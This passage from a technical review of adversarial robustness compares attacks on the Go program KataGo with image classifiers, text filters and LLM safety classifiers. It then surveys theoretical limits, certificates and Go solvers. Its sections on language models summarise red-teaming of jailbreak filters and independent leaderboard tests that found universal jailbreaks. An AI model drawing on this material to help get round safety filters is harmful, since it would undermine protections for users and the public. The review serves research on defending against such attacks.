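Adversarial training can hide gradients too. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks to recognise handwritten digits under three kinds of change at once. The networks seemed robust to attacks that used gradients, but got only about half the digits right when the researchers added attacks that did not use them.

### Why Go has no comparable score

A robust accuracy of 73.71% has a definite meaning because researchers have agreed on how much the attacker may change each picture. AutoAttack found no change within that limit that caused a misclassification for 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures. In Go, only the rules limit the attacker, and a score based on a compute budget would depend heavily on how well the attacker used it.

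Scores for image classifiers and Go programs also differ in how much control the attacker has over the cases being averaged. An image attacker must use the pictures it is given, so a network that is vulnerable on a quarter of them still classifies the rest correctly. A Go adversary can steer game after game into the one kind of position that the victim misjudges.

The image classifier also trained against far more attacks than KataGo did. PGD finds an attack on a picture in a few gradient steps, so the leading CIFAR-10 classifier could train on about 500 million attacked pictures, each altered to exploit the network as it was at that moment. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo trained against only nine adversaries, none of which adapted while it trained. New attacks within the agreed limit seldom lower an adversarially trained classifier's score by much, probably because PGD already finds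 changes close to the most damaging ones that limit allows. In Go, there is no such assurance that victim-play finds the strongest attacks, because each new search found another way to win.

The rules of Go always determine who has won, whereas an attack on a picture can change what it shows and leave the correct label in doubt. The defended KataGo's losses were therefore real errors, and none could be due to a flaw in the test like the one Bartoldson and colleagues found in CIFAR-10.

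## Experiments with text classifiers and language models

Unlike attackers in Go or on the usual image benchmark, someone attacking a language model can send it almost any text. Developers have used adversarial training to protect text classifiers, especially filters that block harmful text. Much as in Go, the trained filters stop most attacks of the kinds they were trained on, but people who keep looking have usually found others. Larger models learn more from each example, though nobody yet knows whether size will give defenders an advantage over attackers.

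### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would almost never fail, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. In their task, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A classifier is meant to block the new sentence if it describes an injury to a character. If the classifier blocks the sentence, the model tries again. The system fails when the classifier misses an injury. The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

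The first version of the classifier trained on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly without injuries. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier rated as safe. This added 1,492 passages to the training data.
2. A language model paraphrased the contractors' passages, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool that helped them find failures, which added 4,904.

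Each time, the researchers removed as many ordinary passages as they added, so that a larger training set couldn't explain any improvement.

They also set the classifier to block any sentence it rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which meant blocking about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little damage to quality, because the language model could write another sentence. When people compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

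Failures clearly became harder to find after adversarial training. Contractors' average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. At such low failure rates, even 100,000 passages are too few to show a modest improvement.

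### Why the filter was not reliable

People could still defeat the classifier in less than an hour, so it was far from perfectly reliable. Ziegler and colleagues claimed that the strict cut-off gave a high degree of worst-case reliability on this task, but acknowledged that adversarial training had not eliminated failures. The contractors' later examples were often borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. However, members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and found direct descriptions of injury that the classifier accepted.

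Later that year, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) gave a more critical account. It described a passage with an obvious injury that the final classifier had rated as 0.10% likely to contain one. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The team also regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

The classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have rated more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as harmless, although most contained injuries. It caught some of the injurious passages only because the real cut-off was so strict. KataGo, by contrast, quickly learned to beat nearly every adversary it trained against. The team blamed the small size of its classifier, which had 304 million parameters.

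dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, and not from understanding injuries better. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could keep repeating a tactic that worked. More frequent updates might have forced them to find different failures. The team therefore doesn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't produce a reliable filter.

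### Does a larger model help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Some of the researchers had also worked on the attacks against KataGo.

The researchers turned the models into classifiers for six tasks. Four were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, and picking the more harmless of two. The simplest tasks were checking whether two passwords matched and saying which of two words was longer. A separate test measured whether chat models refused harmful requests. They then ran automated attacks that change a small part of the text, and counted how often a model's correct answer became wrong.

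Model size alone was an unreliable defence. When the task was classifying film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and in a task involving word lengths, size made no difference.

The researchers next trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary text. They also strengthened the attack as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved. The defended Go networks and most image classifiers,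 by contrast, lost some ordinary performance.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute in total, because each round required more. Large and small models improved at about the same rate, so the larger ones kept any advantage they had at the start but did not increase it.

How well the protection carried over depended on the new attack. It held against a stronger version of the attack used in training and against a different but weaker attack. When the attack changed a slightly different part of the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it changed a part far from the one used in training, no model was reliably protected. The researchers ran this last test only once for each model because it took so much compute.

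### The attacker's compute and the defender's

For a model of fixed size, the results on compute roughly follow the formula

$$A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

where $D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ is the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. The constant $k$ sets the overall level, and $s$ determines how quickly the attacker's requirement rises as the defender spends more. In the main comparison, on spam, Howe and colleagues found that $s$ was below 1 for every size of model. Doubling $D$ therefore less than doubled $A$. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. If both sides kept doubling their compute, attacks would succeed more and more often.

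The long-run case for the defence depends on $k$, which rose as the models got larger. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and the defender spends 100 units of compute, so $A = 10k$. The attacker needs 10 units if $k=1$, but 200 if $k=20$, which is more than the defender spent. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend, even if $s$ stays below 1 for each model.

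This extrapolates to models larger than any trained in this way. The attacks run the model many times, so part of the increase in the attacker's compute comes simply from larger models taking more compute to run. The defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Adversarial training protects every later input, whereas $A$ is the compute for attacking just one, so equal compute isn't a natural break-even point either. This favours the defender unless the attacker finds a reusable attack and can also spread the compute over many uses. Training methods that need less compute might help the defender too, and Howe and colleagues mention latent adversarial training as a possibility.

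### Filters for deployed language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to provide help it is supposed to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a field, so someone who finds one can reuse it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built to defend against universal jailbreaks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One filter reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer. Their training data included harmless and harmful text written by a language model, along with attacks that a language model generated from descriptions of known methods.

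The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

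A later version, for questions about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of attempted jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the researchers tested this version on a fixed set of automated attacks, not on thousands of hours of attempts by people. The two experiments therefore don't show that the same filter can withstand determined attackers and refuse few ordinary requests.

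In a further comparison of five filter sizes, larger filters caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data also helped.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that more testing had found two kinds of attack that got past filters of the earlier design. They compared that design with three new ones. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

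| Design | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

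Checking the request and answer together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious attacks. The researchers applied their existing request filter to the whole conversation without special training. The gain therefore probably came from the extra context and from using a larger model to check the answers, not from more adversarial examples.

The production version has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. If it had been as weak as the original design, testers would have expected about four serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some of the tests.

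Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding an attack that got all eight questions answered. The paid testers had found no such attack on the two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paid testers' failure was therefore weak evidence of what more capable attackers could do.

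### Independent tests in 2026

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the institute involved in the KataGo research, tested each of four leading language models with 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented methods. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the institute found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search on the other two models had cost more than $14,200 without success.

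FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use, so the weaker models could probably improve a good deal without new research. But FAR.AI warns that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. The test applied combinations of known methods to complete systems with several safeguards, so it can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

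The UK's AI Security Institute has had more success against leading models. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, says the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. These findings don't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's, since the models, attacks and standards of success may all have differed.

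Evidence of this kind may become scarcer. Kelly (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the institute would reportedly not get access to test the two companies' new models.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

In both Go and language, how well a defence handles known attacks has been a poor guide to how well it handles new ones. New attacks have also tended to exploit weaknesses that earlier versions already had. The passages that fooled the final injury classifier worked nearly as well on its earlier versions, and the last adversary in the nine-round Go experiment beat every earlier victim. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly, as with the cyclic attack.

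Some text classifiers have trained on far more attacks than the Go systems did. The automated method of Howe and colleagues produces 200 adversarial examples per round, while each round of the Go experiment produced one adversary. If the Go defence failed mainly because it trained on too few attacks, text classifiers might do better wherever automated attacks cover the real threats. Ziegler and colleagues relied on people to find failures and had far fewer independent examples.

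Unlike KataGo, a superhuman player, the injury classifier was a small model that often failed to understand what it read. A more capable model might therefore have avoided many of its mistakes without any better method of adversarial training.

Unlike a Go program, a filter can refuse, and one that blocked everything would stop every attack. Figures for a filter's protection therefore mean little without the share of harmless text it blocks. The acceptable share depends on the use. The story generator could discard a quarter of its harmless sentences, but few people would accept a chatbot that refused a quarter of their questions.

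Attacks that get past a filter may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on a set of difficult science questions and found that the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. In Go, by contrast, a win counts in full however strangely the adversary played.

The comparison is weakest in judging whether an attack has succeeded. The rules of Go determine who won, but people can disagree about whether a sentence implies an injury or whether an answer gives dangerous help. Howe and colleagues could guarantee for only two of their tasks that the attack left the right answer unchanged, and they checked samples by hand for the others. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade answers by how much of the expected information they contained. Their most successful testers mainly exploited this grading instead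 of defeating the filters, for example with long answers that scored well but would have been much less useful than those of an unprotected model.

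## Theory: whether worst-case robustness can be obtained

New attacks have beaten every defended KataGo network that researchers have attacked. Theory establishes that a robust Go player exists, but it doesn't settle whether training can find one or whether researchers could confirm that it had. Most of what theorists have proved about learning concerns classifiers, and nobody can yet verify that a player is robust on the full board.

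### A perfect strategy for Go

Go has a strategy that no opponent can exploit. So does every finite game in which two players with opposed interests take turns, see everything and leave nothing to chance. The proof works backwards from the end of the game:

1. Mark every finished game as a win for Black or White. The half point added to White's score rules out ties.
2. Take a position where every legal move leads to something already marked. If any of these moves wins for the player to move, mark the position as won for that player. Otherwise mark it as lost.
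3. Repeat until the marking reaches the empty board.

The superko rule guarantees that this process ends, because players may not place a stone that recreates an earlier arrangement of the board, and the number of arrangements is finite. It also means that a "position" here has to include the whole history of the game.

A player that always picks a winning move when there is one has zero exploitability, and it can also do as well as possible against any given mix of opponents. In a won position it beats everyone, so taking risks against weak players can't improve its results. In a lost position a perfect opponent would win anyway, so the player can choose whichever move gives it the best chance against ordinary opponents.

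The proof doesn't show that a network of practical size could play this strategy. The marking covers an enormous number of positions and histories, and a network could match it only if a compact set of rules could generate the right moves.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Image classifiers have no such guarantee. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and $d+1$ numbers that serve as clues:

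$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the strong clue $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. Each weak clue is almost pure noise, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every clue by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong clue but can move the mean of the weak clues to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign of their average wrong about 99.9% of the time.

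Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on 1,000 ordinary inputs, so it makes only ten mistakes. In 50 of these inputs the strong clue is wrong and disagrees with the weak ones, so the classifier can follow the strong clue in at most ten of them, or 20%. The attack makes the weak clues point to the wrong class in all 1,000 inputs. The strong clue is still right in 950, but these look just like the ordinary inputs in which the clues disagree, so the classifier follows the strong clue in at most 20% of them and gets at most 190 right. In the other 50, both kinds of clue are wrong, and the classifier could get these right only by using up its ten mistakes on ordinary inputs where both kinds are right.

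Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack. The trade-off comes from the task itself, so more data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak clues are slightly stronger, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives an accuracy above 99% that falls below 1% under attack. They also proved that adversarial training on the same task gives a classifier that keeps the accuracy of the strong clue with or without the attack.

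The trade-off arises because the attacker can make an input from one class look like an input from the other. A Go opponent can't do this, because the program receives the real board and its history as input, and every position has one correct evaluation, no matter how the opponent brought it about.

Real pictures may not force this trade-off either. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. A classifier that assigned each picture to the nearest class would therefore resist changes of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual limit, and still classify every original picture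 correctly.

Building this classifier requires knowing where each class lies, including for pictures nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues measured only existing pictures, and in two of the collections they had to set aside a few duplicates and very noisy examples. They conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which fit the training pictures much better than new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two robust training methods.

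### A shared optimum that training misses

Training can also produce a trade-off when the task doesn't require one. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied attackers that falsify an agent's observations. The study allowed only falsifications that leave the best action unchanged, which excludes conflicts like the one in the two-clue task. Under this assumption, there is a policy that is best both with and without an attack.

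The researchers then trained simulated robots with and without an attacker. The table gives average rewards, and "worst attack" means the most damaging of the six attacks they tried.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
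| Halfcheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training reduced the reward earned without an attack by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way both methods improve the policy in small steps. Training can stop at a point where no small step helps, even if a much better policy exists elsewhere. A very strong attacker creates many more such points, and the policies there tend to be robust but mediocre. When the researchers adjusted the attacker's strength during training, the robots did better both with and without attacks.

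These attackers falsify observations, which a Go opponent cannot do, so the figures don't apply to Go, though the explanation might. The network produced by nine rounds of adversarial training was about 100 rating points weaker than the original, although nothing in Go requires such a loss. But its training differed from KataGo's in other ways, so getting stuck is only one possible cause.

### How much data robust learning needs

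Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it can take far more examples than finding an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for inputs made of $d$ noisy numbers, whose averages are $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other.

Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner is given one example from the first class and uses that example's numbers as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the results and picks the class from the sign of the sum. For an input from the first class, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the learner is almost always right after a single example.

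But most of each weight is noise, with a typical size of about 4 where the true value is 1. An attacker who may change every number by 0.25 can exploit all the weights, including their noise, and lower the sum by 0.25 times their total size, or about 10,200. This removes the whole margin, so the learner does no better than guessing. If the learner averages 25 examples, much of the noise cancels and the same attack lowers the sum by only about 2,900.

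For a fixed size of attack, Schmidt and colleagues showed that about $\sqrt d$ examples are enough in this model. They also proved that no learning algorithm can manage with fewer than about $\sqrt d/\log d$, whatever kind of classifier it produces. The need for extra data depends on the form of the inputs. In a second model, where every number is $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack, none is needed because the classifier can round each altered number back to the nearer value, which removes the attack.

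Both models assume that the examples come from a fixed source and that the attacker makes small changes to them. Neither assumption holds in Go, where a program can generate as many games as its owner can pay for and the opponent influences which positions arise. KataGo had plenty of games but lacked ones that showed why its judgement of rings was wrong, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of those it would need.

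### Problems that take too much computation

A learner might have enough data to identify a robust classifier and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give this as one of four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable. The others are that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too much data, and that researchers haven't yet discovered the right algorithm.

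They first show that data is often not the main obstacle. Suppose a finite list of classifiers includes a robust one for each version of the task that might arise. A learner can then test every classifier on the worst changes to the learner's examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a billion candidates require about one and a half times as many examples as a million. But the computation grows with the length of the list, which may be exponential in the size of the input.

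Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task in which a simple algorithm quickly learns to classify ordinary inputs, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other standard training methods do, needs exponentially many of those averages to find one.

A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), drops the restriction to algorithms of this kind and relies instead on a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in the new task also tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, so the difficulty doesn't come from the classes being too close together.

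Both tasks are artificial, and neither result shows that images or Go positions are equally hard. There is some reason to doubt that the obstacle is this severe in Go, because human amateurs learn to handle rings from a short explanation. However, what they learn may be easy to compute but still hard for a network to find by gradient descent.

### Voting among robustly trained classifiers

Adversarial training can also fail for a reason unrelated to computing time. In its idealised version, the learner takes a family of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain design, and picks one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples under the worst allowed attack. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that the chosen classifier can still have a high error rate on new inputs no matter how many training examples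 the learner has, even if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier.

Montasser and colleagues' result uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of two labels. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a classifier that fits enough examples will also do well on new ones. They built a family with a VC dimension of only 1 for which no method that must choose a classifier from it can learn to be robust.

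The learner can avoid this limit by combining several classifiers from the family. Suppose three classifiers each fail on only one altered version of a picture, and that version is different for each classifier. An attacker can fool any one of them, but no altered version fools two at once, so a majority vote is right on every version. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate form of this idea works for every family with a finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes. However, the number of examples their method needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

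Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, greatly reduced this number with a simpler method:

1. Draw many random samples from the training examples, allowing repeats.
2. Train one classifier on each sample so that it makes as few errors as possible under the worst attack.
3. Label new inputs by majority vote.

If the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, the error under attack is at most a constant times $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of examples, plus a small term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the bound.

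The number of training runs can still be a problem because it grows with a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $d=10$. Montasser also proved that some families need this many runs, however many examples the learner has. But for many natural families the dual dimension is much smaller, and the runs can be done in parallel because they are independent.

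The guarantee assumes that each run finds the worst attack on every training example and the best classifier against those attacks, which adversarial training only approximates. This assumption keeps the classifiers from sharing the same weakness too often. If most of them failed on the same altered inputs, similar failures would appear among the training examples, where a perfect attacker would find them and training would remove them. Go programs lack this protection. Several programs trained by different teams misjudge rings of stones, so they could easily vote unanimously for a wrong move.

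The theorem doesn't cover games. It assumes that the original examples come from nature and that the attacker alters each one within a set of changes fixed in advance. In a game, both players' earlier decisions determine which positions arise.

### Why guarantees of convergence give little comfort

The double oracle method adds a best reply to its list of strategies in each round. In a finite game, it is guaranteed to stop eventually at an equilibrium, because there are only finitely many strategies to add.

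The method may take a very long time to reach the guaranteed result. A strategy has to specify a move for every situation that could arise, so with only 100 situations and two choices in each, there are already more than $10^{30}$ strategies. The method needn't visit them all, and in Go the list could in principle stop at one perfect strategy for each colour. But the method isn't guaranteed to find these early.

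It also requires exact best replies. If each reply comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, then when the method stops, neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategy. For Go, nobody knows how large $\epsilon$ is, because a failed attack may only mean that the adversary trained badly.

If training in the nine-round experiment had stopped as soon as an attack failed, it might have ended after the weak fifth adversary and the network might have been judged safe, although the ninth adversary later beat that same network.

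Tseng and colleagues suggest that approximate methods such as policy-space response oracles, or the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might discover the cyclic attack on their own and eliminate the vulnerability through training. That is possible, but the proofs for these methods apply only to idealised versions, so only experiments can show whether they would work in Go.

### Certificates against small changes

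For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no attack within a given limit succeeds. A widely used method is randomised smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and gives the most common answer.

Suppose the noise on each number is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common class has probability $p_A>\tfrac12$. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the probability of that class is still at least

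$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer can't change while this stays above one half, which gives the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$. An attacker who moves the input by 0.5 could lower the probability from 99% to about 91% at worst.

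For a CIFAR-10 picture, the distance combines the changes to all 3,072 colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. If every value changed by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 would allow a change of about 0.021 to each, or about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack allows changes of up to 8 on that scale, so even this confident answer would have no guarantee against it. More noise would increase the radius if $p_A$ stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, which tends to lower $p_A$. Developers estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

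Researchers have extended such certificates to agents that make a series of decisions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several methods. CARRL, from 2020, calculates how low the value of each action could be if the observation were slightly wrong, then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. CROP, from 2022, certifies that an agent would choose the same action if the observation changed by no more than a certain amount, and can also give a lower bound on the agent's total reward. ReCePS, from 2024, bounds the total reward directly and handles more ways of measuring the size of a change.

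Li, Panda and Xiang extended ReCePS to users who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They score a policy with total reward $X$ by

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(X)$$

where a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. With $\beta=-0.1$, a policy that averages 100 with a variance of 400 scores about 80, while one that averages 90 with a variance of 100 scores about 85. In their experiments, training with some aversion to risk generally raised the reward they could guarantee under attack, but too much made the policies overcautious and lowered it again.

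In all this work on agents, the attacker falsifies observations within a small total budget but does not change the real situation. A Go opponent changes the board itself, and by the hundredth move may have placed fifty stones anywhere the rules allow. A certificate for small changes covers almost none of the positions that could result.

Such a certificate might not even be desirable in Go, because moving one stone can decide whether a large group lives. In the 11 by 11 position that researchers used to test a transformer-based program, changing one stone broke the ring and reversed the correct verdict, so a program certified to give the same verdict in both positions would be wrong in one of them.

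### Exact proofs in Go

The proper counterpart of a certificate in Go is a proof that one player wins whatever the other does. The proof is a tree that includes one chosen move at each position where it is the winner's turn, and every legal move where it is the loser's turn, so it covers every possible adversary, including those that nobody has trained.

*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) constructs such proofs for small boards with a program called Sanko. To show that perfect play on a board gives Black a margin of $v$ points, Sanko proves that Black wins if White receives $v-\tfrac12$ extra points and that White wins if given $v+\tfrac12$. On the 5 by 5 board, Black can take all 25 points. Sanko proved this in 16 minutes using six threads. An earlier solver took 5.25 hours running six processes on a slower machine.

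Superko makes such proofs much harder. Two games can reach the same board through different earlier positions, and a winning move in one may be illegal in the other, so a solver can't simply reuse its results. Kharma and Schintke found conditions under which it can. The most important is that none of the boards the winner has to create in the proof occurred earlier in the new game, which ensures that the winner's moves remain legal. A repetition that blocks the loser doesn't invalidate the proof, because it only removes one of the loser's options. On a 3 by 7 board, reusing proofs in this way cut the search by a factor of almost 6,000.

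The rule can also change which captures are possible. Earlier researchers, using a simpler rule against repetition, found that Black could take all 28 points on a 4 by 7 board. Under positional superko, Black wins by only 12. The published line of play fails because White captures a stone and Black can't recapture without recreating an earlier board. In the gift attack, superko likewise kept KataGo from recapturing after it had given up two stones.

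The largest boards Sanko has solved have 30 points. Every two or three additional points multiply the work by about ten, and Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving a 6 by 6 board would take about 50 days or more on their 192-thread machine. If the work kept growing tenfold for every three points, the full board of 361 points would take more than $10^{100}$ times as long.

Even the finished proofs require some trust. Sanko doesn't produce a certificate that an independent program could check, because it would have to record how the proof depends on the game's history. Confidence in the proofs comes from the mathematical argument, many tests against a simpler solver, and repeated runs. Kharma and Schintke published their code and commands so that others can repeat the calculations.

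Solvers can also prove local results on a full-size board. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that determine whether a group can live. When such a solver finds a way to live, it also identifies a relevance zone, the part of the board that the result depends on. The group lives regardless of which stones are outside the zone, so the solver can ignore enemy moves there and reuse the result in any position with the same stones inside.

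The best version solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book, each within five minutes. Shih and colleagues studied seven of these closely, and in two the solver's answer differed from the book's. In one, the solver saved the group but kept less territory, which counts as a failure in the book. In the other, it found a winning first move that the book doesn't give.

The solver uses a neural network to decide where to search, and this network gave wrong estimates for some rare patterns, much as KataGo does. These errors only waste time, because the solver accepts a result only after completing the proof. A Go program could perhaps run such a solver before relying on its own evaluation of a large ring. But a ring on the full board can involve several groups and more than a hundred points, and Shih and colleagues tested only textbook problems, where the fight is usually confined to a small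 area.

### Defences that change during use

If nobody can build or verify a fixed program without weaknesses, the defender might do better to keep changing the program. Victim-play depends on a frozen victim, so Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while adversaries are still trying to learn an exploit.

The nine-round experiment gives some support to this approach, because training the victims took far less compute than training the adversaries. A defender who saw every attack as it developed could respond using a small fraction of the attacker's compute.

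In practice, the defender may see an attack only once it starts winning games. Anyone can train an adversary against a private copy of KataGo and use the attack elsewhere when it works. Updates take time and don't prevent the first losses. Those losses matter little on a Go server but might be serious in other uses.

A defender who controls access to the program can also watch for attacks. Tseng and colleagues point to work by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) on stateful defences, which record past queries to detect an attack in progress. A long series of similar, oddly played games from one account would be easy to notice. But an attacker could spread the games over many accounts, or develop the attack on another program first.

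A classifier can also decline to answer. Montasser describes a line of research in which the system learns from labelled examples of ordinary inputs and also sees the unlabelled inputs it must classify, which may be of any kind. The goal is to make few errors on these inputs while rarely declining to answer ordinary ones. Guarantees of this sort don't require a list of allowed attacks.

A Go program has to move, but in an unfamiliar position it could search for longer, call a solver or ask a person. Longer search may not be enough, since the undefended KataGo still failed in some cyclic positions even with a billion visits. The program would also have to detect when it needed help, and in a cyclic attack KataGo typically estimates a high chance of winning until just before the capture.
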